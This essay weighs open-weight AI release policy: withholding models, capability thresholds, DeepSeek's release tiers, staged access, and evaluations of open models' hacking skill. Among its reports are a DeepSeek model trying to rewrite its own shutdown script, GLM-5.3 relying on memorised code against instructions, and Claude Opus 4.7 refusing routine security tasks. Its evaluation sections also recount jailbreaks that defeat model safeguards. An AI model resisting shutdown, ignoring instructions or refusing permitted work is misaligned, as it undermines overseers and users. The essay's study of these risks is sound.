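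The example also assumes that no other developer publishes anything similar and that defenders gain nothing special from the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a fuller model that drops both assumptions and compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and the harm from a release that nobody can reverse. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards in 7%.

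Those shares are not probabilities, and the share for controlled access moved between 8% and 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the inputs. The ranking depends on how harmful misuse by casual attackers is. Controlled access ranked first in only 2.5% of the cases in which that misuse was least harmful, and in 38% of those in which it was most harmful. The case for withholding is therefore weak for most models, though it is strong for particular ones.

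### Where to draw the line

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the two that OpenAI uses for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete all the engineering without human involvement. OpenAI wrote these thresholds mainly to decide how strongly to protect its closed models, but in 2025 it tested an open model, gpt-oss, against "High". Before publishing the model, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as harmful as possible and reported that even these did not reach the threshold.

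Tse and colleagues think the threshold for withholding a model should be lower for open models than for closed ones. Their framework is notable because Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, wrote it with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. They would judge an open model by what a well-resourced team could make it do through fine-tuning, because open weights give such a team a chance that a buyer of a closed model doesn't get. A model in their green zone can be released in full, one in the yellow zone needs restricted or staged release, and one that crosses a red line stays unpublished until the developer has reassessed it. They also consider society's ability to absorb the harm, so the same model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once hospitals have better security or DNA suppliers check their orders more carefully.

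Thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic has said it is difficult to be confident whether a model passes even the lower of its two biological thresholds. OpenAI could not show definitively that GPT-5 had reached its "High" threshold but treated it as if it had. Developers can also judge a model to be less capable than it is. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI president Brockman admitted in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. A developer that has published a model's weights can't tighten its controls after such a mistake, as a closed developer can, so there is good reason to leave a wide margin of safety.

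Commey argues that two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers can already get an equivalent of one but not the other. A threshold based on ability alone would treat them the same.

### Who holds this view

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). This rule would not restrict most open models, because it applies only to those with dangerous capabilities.

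Bengio and colleagues support much of the reasoning but do not adopt the rule, and their report makes no policy recommendations. They do say that developers should evaluate open models before release, and test them with the safeguards removed, to avoid catastrophic harm. They write that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

Some biosecurity researchers make more specific proposals. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on laboratory-related tasks, endorses keeping highly dual-use abilities (those with both valuable and harmful applications) out of widely available models while giving accredited scientists access to them. For one ability, evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it suggests mitigation "across the board". This goes further than withholding weights because it would apply to closed models too. Kim asks only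 for serious discussion of when developers should publish.

Companies that sell closed models would profit from rules that slowed their open competitors, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms. But the companies' proposals are narrower than their critics suggest. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. He says the tests should determine whether an open model is too risky. OpenAI wants a national framework for evaluating models but has not explained how it would treat open ones, and it signed the July letter supporting them.

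The best evidence that the concern isn't only commercial comes from Z.ai, which had every reason to publish quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is a short time to learn much, and the delay is a far weaker measure than the one OpenAI and Anthropic chose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date for the restriction.

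### Closed models also fail

Keeping a model closed does not make it safe. Far.ai, a research non-profit, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in leading models from xAI and Google. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights would be as hard to recall as published ones, and the thief could remove the safeguards from a model stronger than any released openly.

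This objection weakens the case for withholding but does not overturn it. A closed developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch the model for every user the same day, which is close to the last row of the table above. Theft is worse, but a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. Publication gives the model to everyone, including unskilled attackers who could not have stolen it. The objection is strongest against a developer with poor security. In Commey's simulations, controlled access was the best option in about 26% of the cases where failures of the closed system were least damaging and 13% of those where they were most damaging.

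### Someone else will publish anyway

If another developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model, withholding this one may achieve little. In the invented example, with a 5% chance of danger, each month of open availability brings 10 units of benefit and an average of 7.5 units of harm, a net gain of 2.5. Suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model in one month whatever the first developer does. Publishing now gains 2.5 units and waiting six months gains nothing. Publishing is therefore better, but the choice makes little difference because the rival's model will supply most of the benefit and most of the harm. If the rival is more than about eight months away, waiting is better again.

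If the chance of danger were 10%, each month of open availability would lose 5 units on average. Publishing first would then be a mistake even if the rival were only a week behind. The prospect of a rival's release can reduce how much harm publishing first adds, but it can't make a harmful release beneficial unless that release does some good that the rival's won't.

How long open models take to catch up with closed ones depends on the ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare before others get the same abilities without safeguards. So far, withholding models has given defenders only months to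 do so. An open model that seems equivalent overall may also lack a particular dangerous ability. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best closed models on general benchmarks but was far behind them at writing working exploits.

If every developer expects another to publish, all of them publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one over successive releases. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and would have to include China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

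Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is less worried about late publication. He expects that by the time an open model can help build a biological weapon, governments will have much stronger closed systems that can find the attackers or limit the damage. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, objects that this would require surveillance of open-model users around the world, which no government could set up quickly and few people would want. Its author nevertheless opposes regulating open models today. The essay argues persuasively that a lag of a few months is useful only if somebody builds the defences during it.

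### Defenders lose access too

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can help prevent millions more. Withholding an AI model denies it to defenders who would use it this way. This loss matters most when defenders take longer than attackers to find a substitute. Under the illustrative starting values in Commey's analysis, defenders need 1.43 years on average and skilled attackers need 1.05. After one year, 50% of the defenders and 39% of those attackers would still be without a substitute, so publication would add more to the defence if both groups found the AI model equally useful. If defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, the result reverses. In either case, casual attackers gain nearly the full value of the AI model from publication because they have few other ways to get one like it.

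OpenAI gives the strongest tools to defenders first. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved security teams. This helps large organisations more than volunteers who maintain widely used software and may never apply for access. It also works only if defenders act in time. In one of Commey's examples, where defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

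Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do, so releasing a model to both at the same time may favour the gang. In computer security, defenders can at least use the model to find and repair the flaws that an attacker would exploit. In biology, they would still have to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, so the case for withholding models is strongest there.

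## The case for conditional release and for policing uses

Supporters of conditional release want the choice between full release, restricted access and no release to depend on how safe the developer can show a model to be. Others doubt that limits on release will hold for long. They would rather put the effort into catching people who misuse AI and making banks, hospitals and laboratories harder to attack.

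### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would let developers keep publishing most models in full. If a model passes a danger threshold but would still be valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. The idea comes from medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to volunteers' health data on condition that they protect it. Developers could also offer a "sandbox", in which researchers experiment with a model on someone else's machines without receiving the weights. If no arrangement is safe enough, Özcan and colleagues think the developer shouldn't release the model at all.

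The proposal gives no numbers for the thresholds. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set them with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons, because formal international standards would take too long. The institutes would judge each model by a safety case, made up of a precise claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. A developer might claim, for example, that a skilled team with $100,000 could not fine-tune the model into giving useful help with a chemical weapon. The evidence would be the results of a team that had tried, and the developer would have to argue that real attackers would do no better.

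In its later advice to the EU, the Centre for Future Generations asks for stronger evidence as a model's abilities, field of use and setting become riskier, so the maker of a small translation model would need to provide little evidence.

Experts will sometimes disagree about where a threshold lies. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biology, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that creating a biological threat with AI still took substantial expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and presented the danger as less urgent, while RAND tested general-purpose models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. An institute might just keep monitoring models if it relied on the first report, but already restrict some of them if it relied on the second.

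### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published its own release tiers on December 3, 2026. 刘 (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) that the company rates each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The rating depends on how the model compares with others in that area.

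| Level | The model's ability in one area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to a red line, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an analysis that documents a safety margin below the red line |

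DeepSeek tests any model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters don't come with the weights. In an outside evaluation in November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Testing only the online service would have made the downloadable model look much safer than it was.

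A drawback of comparing models with one another is that a model rated L3 today could be L1 next year because rivals have published stronger ones, although nobody has shown that it is safe. This may be reasonable for any single release, since a model weaker than those already in circulation adds little harm. But over many releases it allows the gradual build-up of risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 when it published gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard is "a moving target".

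DeepSeek's red lines could stop the drift if they don't change as competitors improve. But the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models.

### The stages between closed and open

Developers who widen access in stages usually start with a few invited testers. Testers who can only send prompts may find ways around the safeguards, but they have to fine-tune the model themselves to learn what someone with the weights could make it do. Researchers at UK AISI consider such full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open models, along with careful selection of the training data. Even so, a few testers working for a few weeks will miss things that millions of users would find.

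If the developer then gives the weights to vetted researchers, more people can study the model and check each other's results. This takes paperwork and favours well-known universities, and the weights may leak. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Özcan and colleagues would use verified downloads for models that have already passed a danger threshold. This is hard to defend if a leak would be catastrophic, because a single leak turns gated access into full release. A sandbox is safer for such models, though researchers then depend on its operator for computing time and for permission to run each kind of experiment.

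In a split deployment, the developer publishes part of a system and keeps the rest on its own servers. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* points out that developers can open or restrict each component separately. They could publish most of a language model's layers but keep the last few. The user's computer would run the published layers and send the results to the developer's server, which would run the remaining layers and return the next word fragment. The developer could then see how heavily each user relies on the model and cut off anyone it suspects of misuse.

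But a split model would give little independence to a hospital that wanted it, because the hospital would still need the developer's server to generate every word. Somebody with enough skill and computing power might also train a substitute for the missing layers. The fewer layers the developer keeps, the less computing power this is likely to take.

A developer can also release a model in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions between February and November 2019. It looked for misuse before releasing each larger version and found no strong evidence of any. Releasing a small version first shows how people use it, but reveals little about abilities that only the largest version has. Rivals may also publish an equivalent model before the staged release is finished. Two computer scientists from Brown University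 trained and published their own copy of the largest GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original. The nine months OpenAI took is also longer than the current gap between the best open and closed models.

Full release teaches people the most about a model, but the developer can apply the lessons only to its next one.

### Who would pay for the tiers and enforce them

Vetting researchers, running sandboxes and repeating tests all cost money. Özcan and colleagues think developers who believe in openness should pay for the access systems, but a company that does so has to compete with others that don't. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The same year, Anthropic strengthened the protections around its closed model Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while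 DeepSeek openly published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general benchmark. That benchmark didn't measure weapons risks, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but outsiders couldn't tell without a common test.

A government can make tiers compulsory only for companies it can regulate. China's choice matters most because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. In his July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and then called for AI to be kept secure and controllable. For now, DeepSeek is enforcing its own rules. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doesn't assume that companies will keep such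 promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

In the United States, a licence requirement for publishing weights might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

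Governments may have more influence as customers. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that when two AI products are equally capable, public bodies should prefer the one with published safety evaluations. This would give companies a commercial reason to test their models, even in countries where no law requires it. It wouldn't affect developers with no interest in selling to governments.

The tiers are therefore most convincing as a standard for the few companies that can build the most dangerous models, provided they all follow it.

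### The American advice to monitor

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden had asked for advice in a 2023 executive order, and NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify limits on the models then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against warning signs, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

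That advice was sensible for the models of 2024, but much has changed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, the same month that DeepSeek released R1. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are now Chinese, so American limits on release would not apply to them. Hedlin wants the United States to make building its own safer open models a national priority.

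The US government now has a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release, based on an executive order from June 2026. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the system exempts open models made by American companies, and that in August the White House had no plans to publish the rules. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The government has followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open models, but it has left American ones out of a review that could have supplied the evidence NTIA wanted.

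### Why restriction may make misuse harder to see

Limits on access could also backfire. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if people lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative, many will keep using AI where regulators can't see it, through unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and providers in countries with looser rules. Most countries can't train advanced models. Only 39 have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For the rest, running a small version of a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have their own AI.

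The evidence comes from related cases. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. These cases show that people get around restrictions, but not how many people the restrictions stop. If a ban stopped nine users in ten and the tenth continued in secret, regulators would see less of the remaining use, but there would be far less of it. Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme abilities, and objects mainly to imposing them without an alternative.

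Gomes would supervise open models through the chips used to train and run them. New AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant component that could prove certain facts about a computation, such as how much computing power went into training a model, without revealing the model. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. At first there would be only a few rules. Large training runs would leave a signed record, the most capable models would run only on registered installations, and chips that failed to report in regularly would lose some of their abilities. Several parties would have to approve any shutdown, so that no single government could abuse the power.

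Old chips would stay outside the system for years, as Gomes admits. The rules also fit open models poorly. Gomes criticises European law for relying on thresholds of computing power, because the fine-tuning that removes safeguards uses far less than those thresholds. Recording only large training runs would miss this fine-tuning too. If the strongest models ran only on registered installations, people couldn't freely download and run them, so they would no longer be open in the usual sense.

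### Strengthening society's defences

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They conclude that society can't rely only on stopping the spread of such models or training them to behave well. They favour a mix of defences, call resilience the most neglected part of it today, and want resilience to "become central".

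*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) developed this idea earlier and distinguished between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. If a fraudster imitates a relative's voice to ask for money, police can arrest the fraudster, the bank can hold an unusual transfer until it has called the customer back, and the victim can get a refund. These measures work whether the fraudster used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all, which is the best reason to invest in resilience. They also work against the misuse of models already in circulation.

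In biology, companies that synthesise DNA can check what customers order, and governments can monitor sales of sensitive equipment and materials. The Centre for Future Generations adds that the specialised data needed to adapt a model for a dangerous purpose is often harder to get than the model, so protecting the data may achieve more than controlling the weights.

These defences need money and time. According to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". The Centre for Future Generations, however, finds that European funding goes largely to computing power and model training, and that comparatively little goes to resilience. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they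 can protect themselves against its risks.

Kapoor and colleagues believe that human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society. This is a problem for their own remedy, because defences depend on the same slow organisations, while attackers can adopt AI with much less care. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention, largely because it is so hard to show that a tool will be safe in practice. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

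A person who wants to make a biological weapon still faces other delays, because they need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The fastest way to build resilience is probably to add to those delays. It is easier to get DNA suppliers to check their orders than to change how every hospital works.

### When one misuse is enough

Policing prevents the most harm when offenders repeat their crimes. If a gang would steal €5,000 a day for two years and the police stop it after 60 days, they prevent 92% of the roughly €3.65 million loss. If the gang would do all the damage in a single attack on the first day, an arrest 60 days later prevents none of it. The arrest might deter others, but it is unlikely to deter people who expect to die in their own attacks or believe nobody will trace them.

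For most fraud, harassment and propaganda, policing harmful uses is a reasonable alternative to restricting models. It isn't enough for a pandemic weapon, where safety depends on defences already in place and on preventing people who would use such a weapon from being able to make one. Özcan and colleagues want preparation to reinforce controls on dangerous models rather than replace them, which seems right for biology.

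Cyberattacks differ in how much time they leave for a response. A gang that extorts one company after another gives investigators time to learn its methods and warn the next victim. But if an attacker can use the same flaw against thousands of hospitals in one night, only those that have already repaired it are safe.

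## How much harm open release adds

If a thief could have broken into a bank with a closed model, an older open model or ordinary hacking software, publishing a new open model added little to that theft. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm that a release does add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. As a sum, it is

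(expected harm if the developer publishes the weights) − (expected harm if it doesn't)

Nobody can observe both amounts, because the developer either publishes or doesn't.

An open model can be used in many more crimes than its release adds. Suppose 100 people want to break into companies this year. With ordinary tools, 20 of them would succeed. If they could also misuse closed models, 26 would succeed, and adding a new open model would raise that to 30. All 30 might use the open model because it is cheap and private, and police would then count 30 crimes committed with it, but its release would have added only four. If the closed models' safeguards worked perfectly, only 20 people would succeed without the open model, so its release would add ten. The marginal risk of an open model therefore depends partly on how well other companies protect their closed ones.

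Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for analysing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, perhaps with the help of AI.
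6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviews seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and finds the analysis incomplete in six. Those six aren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they don't show that open models have added risk. For example, a language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so can a web search.

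Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual deepfakes but low for finding flaws in software. Hackers had used automated tools for years to find flaws, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in doing so with open models. The judgement about software dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers and would invest in using them.

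The six steps don't settle whether a developer should publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the steps include no way to weigh the risk against the benefits and cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### How far open models trail in hacking

The capability lag, the time open models take to match the best closed ones, helps limit marginal risk. In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of four to seven months for hacking, based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that normally need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second used "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about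 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined the results of several hacking benchmarks into a single score, using a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model with 400 more points should solve about 91% of them. The research group Epoch AI has its own index of hacking ability and lists the latest result in *Open-weight models*.

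| Measured by | Published | Open model | Test | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
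| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best open models since January | General index | – | 4 months on average |

The rows for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 probably aren't evidence that the gap widened between July and October. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so a lag of six to seven months puts it level with closed models from January or February 2026. AISI and CAISI had already placed the older GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from February. If all three estimates measured the same thing, GLM-5.3 would be no better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Other tests found it much better, so the estimates come from scales that aren't comparable.

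The choice of task explains part of the difference. GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's short tasks than on the long attacks, where it stalled partway. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few ranges to run them on, and because a model that stalls may either lack hacking skill or have lost track of a long plan. An attacker who can supply the plan would care mostly about the model's hacking skill.

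Timing also matters because closed models improve in jumps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, so AISI warns that this result doesn't predict how soon an open model will make the same jump. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates a related problem with OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek R1 matched 4.3 months later. One could date that gap to September 2024, when the closed model appeared, or to when the open one caught up. Knowing how much time defenders have today requires the first kind of figure, which isn't available until an open model has caught up.

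A statistical bias can also make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually try more of them than open models. AISI thinks it also slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Developers may rate their own models more favorably than outside testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on programming tasks that CAISI had created and kept private so that the model could not have seen them in training.

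All of these lags are short. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets it as an admission that governments can no longer keep advanced hacking abilities away from attackers.

But the lag measures only ability, and a less capable open model can still add harm, for instance by making attacks cheaper. AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, though each would make less progress. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2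 costs roughly half as much to run as the leading American models. Low prices aren't unique to open models, but competition between hosting companies helps keep open models' prices low.

### What Kimi K3 could do

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most careful published comparison of an open model with its closed rivals. The two institutes published it on July 23, four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights. They used ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon benchmark of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, earning partial credit for each stage it reaches.

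Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The gap with the best closed models was clearest at the most serious stage, when an attacker can run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while two of the closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

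That single success shows that an open model can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once somebody has given it a way in. But the simulated network has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through the network. Real companies often have weak security too, but their networks rarely have all of these features together.

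The institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the American models so refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This is the right way to compare ability, but it can mislead about marginal risk, because the public can't use those versions. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The scores therefore understate how much Kimi K3 adds to what a criminal could do with the closed models available to the public.

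Both institutes are government bodies and sell no models, but CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Finding that a Chinese model is well behind suits that aim. The joint work with British testers makes a biased result less likely. The finding also undercut the alarm about Kimi K3 in Washington that July. The assessment's main weakness is its small size. The way Moonshot hosted the model meant the institutes could run only some of their tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. Results on that benchmark also vary slightly from one occasion to the next. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 a slightly different score, 21.4%.

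### How much GLM-5.3 changed

GLM-5.3 was a bigger step. Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. Its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, and it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, concluded on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor of developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This makes it less likely that Z.ai exaggerated its figure to advertise the model.

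Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Anthropic, tested how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they report that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques didn't work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and that it can also help defenders.

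Anthropic sells closed models and chose its own as the comparison. It had also restricted Mythos Preview in April, saying that similar abilities would soon spread, so the result supports its earlier decision. The finding about ability is still well supported. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's September 17 assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model for hacking. The safeguard figures are a less reliable measure of marginal risk, because users could have removed stricter safeguards too.

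The AI security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). As a security company, Irregular has some interest in drawing attention to such threats.

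But Irregular also found a reason to doubt some high scores, including those of closed models. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts it examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training, which helped it notice what had changed. It did this even when told not to. A model that succeeds this way with well-known software may do worse with private code that was not in its training data, such as a bank's.

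The most worrying result for ordinary users came from Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models. In October it reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Publishing a fix before distributing it has always carried some risk, because a skilled attacker can work out what it repairs, but many more people can afford to try when an exploit costs about $1,000.

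None of these tests measured harm. They are good evidence for the fourth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps because they show what an attacker could get from an open model. They are much weaker evidence on whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, or whether real defences would have stopped the attack. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models.

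### Refusals and biology

Two evaluations of GLM-5.2 seem to conflict on whether it refuses dangerous requests. The Next Web reported that SaferAI, Papadatos's organisation, found that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given. CAISI found that it refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards.

The wording of the requests probably accounts for much of the difference. GLM-5.2 usually declined the 30 requests CAISI wrote with an openly stated criminal purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a crime. A misuser who leaves out the motive would therefore get help from GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. It would presumably also have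 frustrated many honest users, since security professionals ask for exploits every day.

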